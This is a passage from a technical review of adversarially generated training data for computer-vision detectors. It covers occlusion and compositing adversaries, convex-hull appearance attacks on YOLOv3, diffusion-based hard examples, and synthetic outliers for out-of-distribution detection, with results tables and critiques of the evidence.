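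A simpler method soon matched the occlusion network. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) describes a technique that covers a random rectangle in half of the training examples, with no learned component. Its detection experiments follow A-Fast-RCNN's training procedure, so the scores are fairly comparable. A version that erases inside the object boxes reached 71.0% with VGG16, the same score as the occlusion network. Both methods also helped some of the same classes. Average precision for bottles rose from 37.6% to 46.6% with the occlusion network and to 46.0% with random erasing. For potted plants, it rose from 28.4% to 37.4% with the occlusion network and to 43.1% with random erasing. Apparently, hiding part of the image mattered more for these classes than choosing which part to hide.

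*Improving Object Detection with Inverted Attention* (2019) targets cells without a second network. It uses gradients to calculate how strongly the score for the correct class depends on each cell, then suppresses the most influential cells. The detector already computes most of these gradients during training. The method reached 71.6% with VGG16, slightly above the full A-Fast-RCNN. With ResNet-101, a deeper network, it reached 74.7%, compared with 73.6% for A-Fast-RCNN. These results suggest that a trained adversary was probably unnecessary for occlusion.

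### Choosing where to paste an object

*Learning to Generate Synthetic Data via Compositing* (Tripathi, Chandra and colleagues, 2019) lets the adversary control an object's place in the scene. The system has a synthesizer $S$, the detector or other model to be trained, $T$, and a discriminator $D$. The synthesizer takes a background photograph $b$ and a cut-out object $m$, such as a person, and outputs six numbers that set the object's rotation, shear, horizontal and vertical position, and horizontal and vertical scale. A spatial transformer applies these settings, and alpha blending, which mixes object and background colours along the outline, produces the composite image $f$. Every step is differentiable, so the synthesizer can learn which way to move the object directly from the gradient of the detector's loss. The object's position in the composite is known, so its bounding box doesn't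 need to be labelled by hand.

For each candidate box, the detector minimises

$$L_T = -\log p^{c} + \lambda\,[c>0]\,L_{loc}(r,v).$$

Here $p^c$ is the probability that the detector assigns to the correct class $c$, and $L_{loc}$ measures how far its predicted box $r$ lies from the true one, $v$. The bracket equals 1 for objects and 0 for background, since background has no box to locate. The discriminator maximises

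$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{r}\log D(r) + \mathbb{E}_{f}\log\big(1-D(f)\big),$$

where $r$ now stands for a real photograph. The full objective is

$$\max_S \min_T L_T + \min_S \max_D L_D.$$

Both terms depend on the synthesizer, which is rewarded for placing the person where the detector fails and for making the composite hard to tell from a real photograph. Unlike A-Fast-RCNN's adversary, it can also be rewarded when the detector misplaces a box, not only when the detector predicts the wrong class.

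The supplement, *Task-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2019), describes the training cycle. The synthesizer trains for 1,000 batches while the detector and discriminator stay fixed. It then produces 100 batches of composites from random pairs of people and backgrounds, and the system adds to the dataset only those in which the detector gives the person a probability below 0.5. The detector and discriminator then train on the enlarged dataset for three passes. The cycle runs five times.

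After one round of this training, the detector still made errors on some people in real test photographs who were very small, horizontal or heavily hidden. In the next round, the synthesizer produced small, horizontal and cut-off people. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that the synthesizer was following the detector's real weaknesses. It was limited, though, because a cut-out of a standing person turned on its side still has the limbs, clothes and shadows of someone standing, not lying down.

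If only pasted people have blended edges, the detector can learn that a blended edge means "person". An earlier method varied the blending so that no single kind of edge would reveal the object. Tripathi and colleagues instead cut out object-shaped pieces of background and blended them into other backgrounds in the same way as the people. A blended outline could then contain a person or a patch of wall, so it no longer indicated a person.

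They tested the system on people in VOC 2007 with SSD, a detector that predicts all its boxes in one pass. The table below gives average precision as they added components one at a time, with a required overlap of 0.5 in one column and a much stricter 0.8 in the other.

| Training data and method | Overlap 0.5 | Overlap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No composites | 78.93 | 29.52 |
| Composites from the synthesizer | 79.02 | 29.64 |
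| + faulty cut-outs removed | 79.13 | 30.72 |
| + dropout in the synthesizer | 79.02 | 30.80 |
| + blended patches in backgrounds | 79.34 | 31.25 |
| + equal numbers of real and synthetic images | 79.61 | 31.96 |
| + discriminator | 79.53 | 32.22 |

The total gain is 2.7 points at the stricter overlap, but the synthesizer by itself added only about 0.1. Cleaning the data gave the largest single improvement, since about 10% of the images had outlines that disagreed with their boxes. The discriminator helped slightly at the stricter overlap and made no real difference at the looser one. Each row of the table builds on the one before, so the synthesizer may have contributed more after the other problems were fixed. Even so, these results are a reason not to credit the whole gain to the adversary.

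Two earlier pasting methods made the detector worse when used with the same people and backgrounds. Random placement lowered average precision at 0.5 overlap from 78.93% to 76.65%, and placement guided by a model of visual context lowered it to 76.81%. Tripathi and colleagues also report that their method produced more than twice as many hard positives as these two, where a positive is hard if the baseline detector fails to find the person. The synthesizer is trained to cause such failures, so the higher count shows that the optimisation worked but is little evidence that the images were useful.

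Random pasting did much better on the GMU Kitchen dataset, where the detector looks for 11 specific grocery products. It raised mAP from 86.3% to 88.8%, and the trained synthesizer reached 89.8%, so most of the improvement came without an adversary. The discriminator was left out because it brought no noticeable benefit here. A few products gained much more than the average. For example, a bottle of orange Palmolive went from 80.5% to 87.6% with the synthesizer, but fell slightly to 80.1% with random pasting.

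The most striking result was on AffNIST, a set of handwritten digits that have been shifted, rotated and stretched. A classifier trained on ordinary MNIST digits got 17% of them right. With 5,000 synthesizer images it reached about 80%, compared with 40% for 5,000 randomly transformed images. Reaching 90% took 12,000 synthesizer images or 25,000 random ones. But the synthesizer could use exactly the range of transformations that had produced the test set, and nobody knows the equivalent range for street scenes. The result shows that an adversary can search a known space efficiently, which is much easier than guessing what rare real cases look like.

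### Does the placement matter at all?

Researchers still disagree about whether placement is worth learning. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018) reports that random pasting did not improve ordinary object detection with any of the blending methods tested. The paper's explanation is that surroundings matter more for recognising a general category such as "chair" than for detecting a specific product, which depends on fine details of its appearance. This fits the difference between the VOC and GMU Kitchen results.

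Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, came to the opposite conclusion. They pasted objects at random, without modeling context, and found solid gains over strong baselines on COCO. Their best system reached 57.3% box average precision, 1.5 points above the previous record, but it also learned from extra images with machine-made labels, so the 1.5 points do not measure the effect of pasting alone. *Enrich the content of the image Using Context-Aware Copy Paste* (2024) criticizes random pasting for ignoring which objects occur together, and uses vision-language models to find suitable matches.

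The two sides used different datasets and models, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But after Ghiasi and colleagues' results, an adversary that learns where to place objects has to beat well-tuned random placement, not just a detector trained without pasted objects.

### Painting defects onto clean roads

*Joint Training of Image Generator and Detector for Road Defect Detection* (Peng, 2025) presents JTGD, a system that creates the object itself. It starts with a photograph of an undamaged road and a mask that marks where a defect should go and which of four types it should be. A generator based on CycleGAN, a GAN that translates one kind of image into another, then paints in the damage.

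A separate network finds the drivable area, and the system then picks the position, size, shape and type of each box at random, so the generator does not control placement. JTGD can generate new pixels, which the 2019 synthesizer could not, but it cannot search for the places where the detector misses a crack.

Two discriminators check the result. One receives the painted patch and the other the whole image, since a convincing pothole can still sit badly on its road. A further loss compares the generated images with real ones as groups. CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, converts each image into a list of features. The loss is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, between the two groups:

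$$L_{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_f\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_f-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_f)^{1/2}\big).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features of the real ($r$) and generated ($f$) images. The distance is zero when the means and covariances match. In Peng's test, this loss reduced the distance from 37.04 to 32.68 and made the edges of the painted defects less obvious.

The adversarial part is the hard-example loss. With $\theta$ for the detector's parameters and $\phi$ for the generator's, it is

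$$L_h = -L_{df}(\theta,\phi) - L_{dr}(\theta),$$

where $L_{df}$ is the detector's loss on generated images and $L_{dr}$ its loss on real ones. The generator minimises

$$L_g + w_h L_h + w_{FID}L_{FID},$$

with $L_g$ rewarding it for fooling the discriminators, $w_h = 1$ and $w_{FID} = 0.1$.

The second term of $L_h$ does nothing for the generator directly. A real photograph stays the same whatever the generator's parameters are, so at each update

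$$\nabla_\phi L_h = -\nabla_\phi L_{df}.$$

The generator influences the loss on real images in the long run, because its pictures change how the detector learns. To use that influence, the system would have to trace the gradient back through the detector's training steps, which Peng does not describe. In practice, the loss rewards the generator only when the detector fails on generated images. This may be preferable, since a generator that maximised errors on real roads would work against the system's purpose.

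The remaining term still allows the familiar shortcut. The mask labels a region as a pothole before the generator paints anything, so bare asphalt inside the box would count as a missed pothole and earn a high reward. The patch discriminator guards against this, because bare asphalt doesn't resemble the real defect patches it trains on. The wrong type of defect is harder to catch, because the discriminator, as Peng writes the loss, checks only whether a patch looks like real damage, not whether it matches the intended type. A realistic crack labelled "pothole" could therefore pass the discriminator and still count as a detector error.

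Once the generator has finished training, it produces a set of images, and the detector trains again on these and the real ones. This set is fixed, so the generator no longer adapts to the detector. Such adaptation seemed to matter most in A-Fast-RCNN's ablation.

Peng tested JTGD on RDD2022, a collection of road images from six countries. The detector's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one confidence threshold, was 61.47% without a generator and 62.52% with one. Adding the FID loss raised it to 62.94%, and adding the hard-example loss, which is the adversarial term, raised it to 63.13%. Generated images added 1.66 points in total, including 0.19 from the adversarial term.

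That last step is weak evidence for Peng's claim that joint training works. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, and retraining the same detector from a different random start could easily change the score by 0.19. Using a hidden test set on the challenge's server guards against tuning on the test images, but it doesn't rule out chance as the cause of a small effect. The evidence for generated defects in general is stronger, though it also comes from single runs.

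JTGD scored 3.93 points higher than Faster Swin, the earlier leading system, with 49 million parameters instead of 253 million. But Peng's detector was already 2.27 points ahead before any generated images were added, because it uses a newer backbone, the network that extracts features. The lead also varied widely by country. In Norway JTGD scored 47.28% against Faster Swin's 34.67%, while in India the two were almost level and in the United States Faster Swin was slightly ahead. Peng doesn't break down the ablation by country, so it isn't clear where the generated defects helped.

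### What newer detectors and generators changed

In the older work too, a better backbone helped more than the adversary. Fast R-CNN with ResNet-101 and no adversary scored 71.8% on VOC 2007, while A-Fast-RCNN with VGG16 scored 71.4%. Adding the occlusion and deformation networks to the ResNet-101 detector still raised its score by 1.8 points.

Many later detectors dropped RoI pooling, which was the bigger change for feature-level adversaries. SSD, the YOLO family and most transformer-based detectors predict boxes from the features of the whole image, so they have no separate grid for each object to mask. *Improving Object Detection with Inverted Attention* compared the two kinds of masking in Fast R-CNN. Masking each object's grid raised mAP from 69.1% to 71.4%, while masking the whole image's features raised it only to 70.2%, probably because most of the masked area was background. On SSD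 the gain was 0.6 points. Editing the image avoids this problem because every detector takes an image as input.

Tripathi and colleagues' 2019 synthesizer could move and stretch a cut-out object, but the object kept the lighting and colours of its original photograph, which caused problems. Current compositing models also adapt the object to its new surroundings. *Chameleon* (2026) trains such a model by taking an object out of a real image, generating a version of it in another style, and teaching the model to restore the original. The model's target is therefore always a real image, whereas earlier methods learned from synthetic composites and learned to reproduce their flaws.

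With a model like this, an adversary would have less need for blended decoy patches. But it would lose a protection of simple pasting, which keeps the object's pixels almost unchanged. A model that repaints an object to suit its surroundings can alter the details that identify it, and the risk grows when the adversary steers a frozen synthesizer to change the object's appearance.

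## How can an adversary change an object's appearance without changing its class?

An adversary can keep a repainted object in its class by mixing the new appearance only from real objects of that class. *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, 2020) is the most complete test of this idea on object detectors. The target was YOLOv3, which newer models have since replaced, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The constraint on appearance still matters because adversaries built on diffusion models in 2025 and 2026 need a similar one.

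### Separate codes for shape and appearance

The adversary uses a synthesizer that stores an object's shape separately from its appearance. A shape encoder divides an object, such as a cow, into 15 parts and maps where each one is. The network learns the parts by itself, so they have no names, but one might roughly cover the head and another the legs. The map records only whether each location belongs to a given part, so it can hold almost no information about colour or texture. An earlier design described every part as a soft oval, which fits the human body but loses the outlines of bicycles and buses.

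An appearance encoder then computes 256 numbers for each location and averages them over each part, so every part gets one appearance code. The decoder can combine one cow's part map with another's appearance codes to draw a cow with the first one's pose and the second one's coat.

Training the synthesizer doesn't require photographs of the same object with different appearances, such as one cow in two colours. The synthesizer learns to reconstruct objects, including from shifted and stretched copies, and to transfer appearances between objects of the same class. A discriminator scores the realism of these hybrids, and encoding a hybrid must recover the appearance used to make it. Shetty and colleagues trained the synthesizer on COCO, which includes the outlines needed to cut objects out.

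To edit a cow in a photograph, the system removes it, and a second network fills the gap with plausible background (inpainting). The decoder then draws the new cow from the old part map, and the system pastes it into the same place. The cow keeps its pose and surroundings, and only the appearance codes change.

### Mixing within the convex hull

If the adversary can change the codes freely, it often takes the familiar shortcut and produces unrealistic images. Shetty and colleagues therefore pick $n$ real objects of the same class as templates, and require each part's code to be a weighted average of the templates' codes for that part. If $V_k^j$ is the code of part $k$ in template $j$, the new code is

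$$V_k^{\text{adv}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_k^{j}\,V_k^{j},\qquad \alpha_k^{j}=\frac{e^{a_k^{j}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}e^{a_k^{m}}}.$$

The weights $\alpha$ are positive and add up to 1, whatever values the coefficients $a$ take. The new code therefore stays inside the convex hull of the template codes, which is a line segment for two templates and a triangle for three. The attack adjusts the coefficients to solve

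$$\max_{a}\; L_{\text{det}}\big[O\big(C_{-x}+G(\Omega_x,V^{\text{adv}})\big)\big],\qquad L_{\text{det}}=\lambda L_{\text{obj}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{cls}}.$$

Here $C_{-x}$ is the photograph without the object, $\Omega_x$ is the object's part map, $G$ is the decoder and $O$ is the detector. $L_{\text{obj}}$ grows as the detector becomes less sure that any object is there, and $L_{\text{cls}}$ grows as its prediction shifts toward a wrong class. Shetty and colleagues left out the loss for box position because including it made the search unstable.

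The search takes ten steps. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, as in PGD, and moves each coefficient by 0.5 in the direction that raises the loss. Shetty and colleagues chose this method because a very confident detector gives tiny gradients, and an ordinary search gets stuck on them. After the last step, the system keeps the version with the highest loss.

A small example has three template cows (white, brown and black) and two parts (head and body). Each code is a single number for darkness, with 0.1 for white, 0.4 for brown and 0.9 for black. All six coefficients start at zero, and the detector's loss rises as the head gets darker and the body paler.

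| | Head weights (white, brown, black) | Head | Body weights (white, brown, black) | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47 |
| After 1 step | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.35 |
| After 10 steps | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.10 |

The result is a white cow with a black head, which matches no single template even though each of its parts matches one. No choice of coefficients can make the head darker than 0.9, and ten steps are enough to nearly reach that limit.

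The real search has 15 coefficients per template, so ten templates would give it 150 settings, and far fewer ways to make noise patterns than a pixel-level attack has. Staying inside the hull doesn't guarantee a correct label, though, because the decoder may produce something odd from a code halfway between two good ones, and a head and body from different animals may not fit together.

### How strong the attack was

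Shetty and colleagues made about 37,000 test images for each version of the attack. YOLOv3 scored 81.2% mAP on the original photographs at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Changing the appearance of one object per image lowered the score to 62.4%, and also changing its position and scale lowered it to 59.5%. Changing all three for two objects per image lowered it to 46.5%. This last score is 57% of the original, a drop of about 43%, though the paper reports it as a 57% drop.

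The starting score is unusually high because the photographs came from COCO's training images. The same detector scored only 46.1% on the COCO test set, so the attack might have a different effect on photographs the detector hadn't seen. The paper also compares the attacked images with untouched photographs and gives no score for objects redrawn without an attack. Removing an object and redrawing it at 128 by 128 pixels could lower the score even if its colours stayed the same.

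PGD, a pixel-level attack, lowered the score to 58.7% when it was confined to one object's box and limited to changes of 8/255. Changing one object's appearance and position lowered it about as much, to 59.5%. Under PGD, the score was 76.2% with a limit of 2/255 and 44.0% with a limit of 32/255.

Editing one object also affected the detector's confidence in its neighbours. With appearance changes alone, confidence fell for 75% of the edited objects and for 59% of the untouched objects in the same images. These figures count any fall, however small, so they are not rates of missed objects. The detector also misclassified some neighbours. In one image, it labelled both an edited cow and the unedited cow beside it "horse".

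### Did people still recognise the objects?

To check the labels, Shetty and colleagues showed people 250 real objects and 250 edited ones, each marked with a box. Three people judged each object, and a majority accepted the label for 99% of the real objects and 93% of the edited ones. When the researchers shuffled the labels, people accepted only 11% of them, so they were evidently paying attention.

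Roughly one edited object in 14 therefore had a label that people rejected. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because people were asked whether the object belonged to a given class and could see the rest of the picture. It is easier to agree that something in a field is a cow than to name it unprompted. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) reports a similar figure for a newer kind of generator, closely related to diffusion models. People still correctly classified 94% of the photographs that the generator had altered to fool a classifier.

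People who accepted a label also rated how typical the object looked, from 1 for very unusual to 5 for very typical. Most real objects got a 4 or 5, while edited ones tended to get a 2 or 3. Flaws in the drawing may explain some of the low ratings. Still, the detector also had trouble with unusual real objects. It found about 70% of the most typical real objects, but only 35–40% of those rated 3 or lower according to the paper, or 20–25% according to its supplement. Either result supports looking for training examples among atypical objects.

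### Four kinds of failure

The failures fell into four groups, two of which were camouflage and occlusion. In camouflage, the object takes on the colours of its background and the detector misses it, as happened with a frisbee, a stop sign and a fire hydrant. In occlusion, which is possible only when the attack controls position, the adversary moves one object partly in front of another and the detector misses the one behind.

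In other images, a small change to an object's surface changed the class that YOLOv3 predicted. It labelled a cow as a horse after a change of colour, and a person as a dog after a slight shift in hue. When a bird was given a brown head and a yellow circle on its body, the detector reported a dog and a frisbee. These errors suggest that YOLOv3 relied heavily on colour and texture where a person would go by shape.

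The last group combines a changed appearance with misleading surroundings. When a dog turned white near some sheep, the model labeled it "sheep", and it labeled a falling person "airplane".

### Training on the edited objects

Shetty and colleagues then attacked objects in the training images and fine-tuned the last two layers of the detector on both the original and edited images. They tested the detector on COCO and on two datasets it had not trained on, VOC and UnRel. UnRel contains photographs of objects in unusual relationships and settings. All scores below are mAP in percent, at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

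| Added to the real training images | COCO | VOC | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.2 | 66.9 | 38.8 |
| Pixel-level attack on one object | 46.3 | 66.8 | 38.4 |
| Appearance attack without the convex hull | 45.8 | 65.3 | 37.9 |
| Object swapped for the template with the highest loss | 46.2 | 66.8 | 39.2 |
| Appearance attack within the hull, random templates | 46.5 | 67.1 | 39.2 |
| Appearance attack within the hull, difficult templates | 46.6 | 67.0 | 39.6 |
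| Appearance and position, one object | 46.7 | 67.3 | 39.4 |
| Appearance and position, two objects | 46.9 | 67.4 | 39.8 |
| Appearance and position, two objects, four rounds | 47.1 | 67.7 | 40.8 |
| AutoAugment | 47.0 | 67.6 | 40.4 |
| AutoAugment, plus appearance and position of two objects | 47.8 | 68.1 | 41.5 |

Without the convex hull, training with the attack made the detector worse on all three test sets, even though a looser limit still kept the codes from moving too far. With the hull and random templates, the detector improved by 0.2 to 0.4 points on all three, but the paper reports no repeated runs, so gains this small could easily be chance. The difference between the two attacks is easier to believe, at 1.8 points on VOC and 1.3 on UnRel. A strong attack was evidently not enough to improve the detector, since the pixel-level attack did about as much damage as the semantic one,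 but training with it didn't help on VOC or UnRel.

In each new round, the system attacked the newly trained detector and then trained it again. Four rounds with two objects per image added 0.9 points on COCO, 0.8 on VOC and 2.0 on UnRel. The larger gain on UnRel fits the idea that atypical examples prepare a detector for unusual photographs, though UnRel's photographs are unusual mostly in their settings, not in the objects' surfaces. The extra rounds also added fine-tuning, which the paper does not separately control for.

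AutoAugment, which applies a ready-made set of edits to the whole image, came within 0.4 points of the four-round result on every test set. It does not adapt to the detector's errors during training. Another untargeted method, which swaps similarly shaped objects between photographs, reached 46.7%, 67.5% and 39.8%, about the same as one round of the attack on two objects.

The adversarial images added something that AutoAugment lacked, since using them with AutoAugment raised the scores by a further 0.8, 0.5 and 1.1 points, almost exactly what they had added without it. But the gain may come from redrawing objects at all, rather than from choosing the appearance that hurts the detector's performance most. The table doesn't include a detector trained on objects with random mixing weights, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

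The supplement gives some evidence that training helped with rare appearances. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the least typical real objects, compared with 5 on those with a typicality rating of 4. The larger figure is uncertain because few real objects had low ratings. The score for resistance to pixel-level attacks hardly changed, going from 58.7% to 59.6% at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

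Editing more objects per image did not always help. After five rounds with one edited object per image, a detector trained on VOC improved from 74.0% to 75.0% on VOC and from 42.9% to 45.0% on UnRel. With two objects, it stayed at 74.0% on VOC and reached 44.3% on UnRel. Many VOC photographs show a single object, so the system had to add a second one, often somewhere it didn't belong.

### Why street scenes needed a different loss

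The method at first barely changed the score on BDD100k, a collection of street scenes from US cities. With equal weight on missed objects and wrong classes ($\lambda = 0.5$), the score rose from 50.7% to 50.8%. On D2-City, a set of driving images from China, it fell from 34.7% to 34.6%.

Shetty and colleagues attribute the problem to the small number of classes in BDD100k. It has only ten, and most are easy to tell apart. To make a detector call a car a pedestrian, the adversary had to change the car so much that it no longer looked real. COCO has 80 classes, and many of them look alike, so a modest change can turn a cow into a horse.

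They therefore set $\lambda$ to 1, so that the adversary was rewarded only when the detector overlooked the object. The edits became more realistic, and the scores rose to 51.4% on BDD100k and 35.1% on D2-City. Scores were slightly lower when the adversary could also move objects, probably because streets have a fairly strict layout. The best gains were under one point, and with the setting that worked on COCO, the method would have seemed useless for driving.

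### Appearance adversaries since 2020

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of this experiment with a diffusion model and a current detector, but later systems cover parts of it, often keeping the label correct in a different way. *VATLD* (2020), a tool for examining traffic-light detectors, looks for the smallest change in an object's code that makes the detector miss it. Staying close to the original should help keep the label correct, but it rules out the large colour changes that a convex hull allows. *Multi-Perspective Data Augmentation for Few-shot Object Detection* (2025) creates difficult objects by blending two classes. This is riskier, because each blend carries the label of the class that the detector is learning, and a person might not always agree with that label.

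The closest diffusion counterpart is *Targeted False Positive Synthesis via Detector-guided Adversarial Diffusion Attacker* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which trains detectors to find polyps, small growths in the bowel. These detectors raise many false alarms, so the adversary generates healthy tissue that the detector mistakes for a polyp. The correct label is "background", which makes these examples hard negatives rather than hard positives.

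Their generator repaints one box in a real image. At each denoising step, the adversary adds a small adjustment $\eta_t$ inside the box:

$$x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta\big((1-m)\odot x_t^{\text{real}}+m\odot(x_t+\eta_t),\,t\big)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, $\mu_\theta$ is the denoiser's estimate of a slightly cleaner image, and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise. The adversary uses the detector's gradients to choose $\eta_t$ so that the detector becomes more confident that the box contains a polyp.

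Zhou and colleagues excluded every polyp from the loss when they trained the generator, so that it learned only what healthy tissue looks like and the adversary could not use it to paint real polyps. Like the convex hull, this limits the adversary's search to appearances that fit the label.

On Kvasir, a public set of 1,000 images, the F1 score rose from 0.941 to 0.969 for a YOLO detector and from 0.901 to 0.927 for DETR, a transformer-based detector. Two pixel-level attacks raised it by at most 0.006. When the generator had also learned to draw polyps, the attack lowered F1 by 0.005 to 0.010 for both detectors on both of the paper's datasets, much as Shetty and colleagues found without the hull. Any single small difference is weak evidence, because the Kvasir test set has only about 100 images and the paper gives two different scores for the plain YOLO detector, 0.941 and 0.937, but this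 drop appeared in all four comparisons.

The strongest attack was again less useful for training than a weaker one. When Zhou and colleagues raised the adversary's step size from 0.003 to 0.005, the share of images that fooled the detector rose from 88.5% to 95.1%, but F1 after training fell from 0.969 to 0.954.

Two systems restrict the adversary in other ways. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), which attacks models that label laser scans, begins its attack only after the early denoising steps have formed the layout of the scene. *SPARED* (2026) trains an image-editing model to fool a detector of AI-made pictures. It rewards the editor only if a separate score shows that the editor made the requested edit, so leaving the photograph unchanged or ruining it earns no reward. An adversary for an object detector could be trained under the same rule, with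 requests such as "paint the van green", although a badly chosen request could still change the class even when the edit is faithful.

Other researchers use a detector's errors without attacking it. In *DetDiffusion*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran a detector on real photographs and marked each object "easy" if the detector found it and "hard" if it didn't. They trained a diffusion model with these marks in its text prompts, then used it to generate new images with every object marked "hard" in the prompt. These objects often had unusual details or poor lighting, like a saddled horse or a dim monitor.

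Faster R-CNN, trained on part of COCO, scored 34.5% mAP with real images alone, 35.2% with added "easy" generated images and 35.4% with added "hard" ones. Most of the gain therefore came from adding generated images at all. "Hard" images also beat "easy" ones for two other detectors, by 0.2 and 0.3 points, so the effect is consistent but very small. *ReCon* (2025) does the opposite and filters out generated objects that are wrong or have low confidence. This protects the labels, but it probably also removes some of the hard positives that an adversary would look for.

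The largest recent gain from editing appearance involved no adversary. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model, Qwen Image Edit, to add camouflage to 360 photographs of military vehicles. They trained GroundingDINO, a detector that accepts class names as text, and tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. mAP rose from 56.8% to 69.9%, averaged over three runs, while covering parts of the training images with black bars gave 62.6%. The score on vehicles without camouflage did not fall.

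Stein and colleagues knew in advance which weakness to address, whereas the adversary of 2020 had to discover camouflage by itself. Their result depended on what the editing model could draw. It produced convincing foliage and netting, but not multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering. Detection of vehicles under that covering fell from 75.4% to 70.9%. After they fine-tuned the editing model on 14 pairs of images, the score rose to 76.5%, and to 79.8% with a larger share of edited images. An adversary that searches through such a model would miss any failure that depends on an appearance the model can't draw.

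## How are unknown objects generated for a detector that must flag them?

Unlike a repainted cow, which must remain a cow, a synthetic outlier must belong to no known class. Random noise meets this requirement, but a detector that has learned to flag only noise may still mistake a sofa on the road for a car. Useful outliers lie just outside the normal data, so most generators for this task are designed to produce examples near that boundary.

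Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, used points on a plane to show why the location of training outliers matters. They trained a small network to be confident on two clusters of normal points and uncertain on 100 outliers. When the outliers came from a square 100 units wide, the network stayed overconfident near the clusters. When they came from a square 40 units wide, it became uncertain everywhere outside the clusters, including distant areas where it had seen no outliers. More outliers would have fixed the first case, but the space of possible images is far too large to fill with them.

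### Samples that leave the classifier unsure

Lee and colleagues generate their outliers with a GAN. The classifier $P_\theta$ trains as in outlier exposure, but with generated images as the outliers:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

Here $U$ gives every class the same probability, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the classifier's output is from it. The generator $G$ and the discriminator $D$ have their own objective:

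$$\min_G \max_D\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{G}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

The first term rewards the generator for images the classifier labels with low confidence, and the other two reward it for images that resemble the training data. These goals conflict because the classifier labels typical training images with high confidence, so the best compromise is an image at the edge of the normal data. Each training round updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier.

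The KL term has the same sign in both objectives, so the generator and the classifier are trained to move it in the same direction. Low confidence is correct for an outlier, although it would be an error for a hard positive. Lee and colleagues' generator is therefore rewarded when the classifier is right, whereas the adversary in the general objective maximises the loss. Only the discriminator is trained against the generator, and it also keeps the outliers difficult.

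One test used CIFAR-10 as the normal data and LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, as the unknown images. With a cut-off that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, a plain classifier rejected 14.0% of the scenes and the jointly trained one rejected 39.1%. When the normal data were photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), joint training raised the rejection rate from 46.3% to 98.9%. In whole-image tests like these, FPR95 usually means the share of unknown images that the classifier accepts, which would be 60.9% for the jointly trained CIFAR-10 classifier. On the road benchmarks, FPR95 is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged as unknown, so the two kinds of figure aren't comparable.

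Real outliers did worse when they were all of one kind. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers rejected 99.8% of house numbers but only 10.5% of LSUN scenes, fewer than with no outliers. Adding an "unknown" class to the classifier reduced the rejection rate on scenes to zero. An ordinary GAN without the uncertainty term often helped, but never as much as the full method.

These results are somewhat optimistic because Lee and colleagues tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, which gave the method some access to the kinds of anomaly it was tested on.

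Their demonstration that the GAN finds the boundary also has a problem. In a two-dimensional example, the generated points lay around the edges of the normal clusters. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) points out that the classifier had already trained on outliers near the clusters, so it had learned the boundary before the GAN started. In the paper's own experiments, training a GAN and a classifier together produced points that covered only part of the boundary, even after much tuning. A generator can satisfy the loss as well by staying in one uncertain spot as by covering the whole boundary. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) makes the same criticism and presents another generator whose points form a closed ring around the data, again in two dimensions.

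### Painting patches into street images

Bogdoll and colleagues describe an early attempt by Nitsch and colleagues to apply Lee's method to driving. The resulting detector classifies one object at a time, so another system has to locate each object first.

A research group in Zagreb adapted Lee's method to models that label every pixel. *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP* (2020) replaced the GAN with a normalizing flow, and Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data*, developed the idea into NFlowJS. A normalizing flow turns an image $x$ into random numbers $z$ through a series of reversible steps. To generate an image, one draws $z$ from a Gaussian distribution and runs the steps backwards. Because they are reversible, the flow can also calculate how probable it considers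 any given image:

$$p_\phi(x) = p(z)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant corrects for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around $x$. A GAN provides no such number. The flow can also generate patches of any size, which helps it imitate both near and distant obstacles.

In each training step, the system picks a random rectangle in a street photograph, with sides of 16 to 216 pixels. The flow generates a patch of that size, and the system pastes it over the rectangle to make a composite image $x'$. The segmentation model, which labels every pixel, then minimises

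$$L_\theta = -\sum_{\text{street pixels}}\log p_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x') + \lambda\sum_{\text{patch pixels}}\mathrm{JS}\big(U,\,p_\theta(\cdot_{ij}\mid x')\big),$$

and the flow minimises

$$L_\phi = -\log p_\phi(x_c) + \lambda\sum_{\text{patch pixels}}\mathrm{JS}\big(U,\,p_\theta(\cdot_{ij}\mid x')\big).$$

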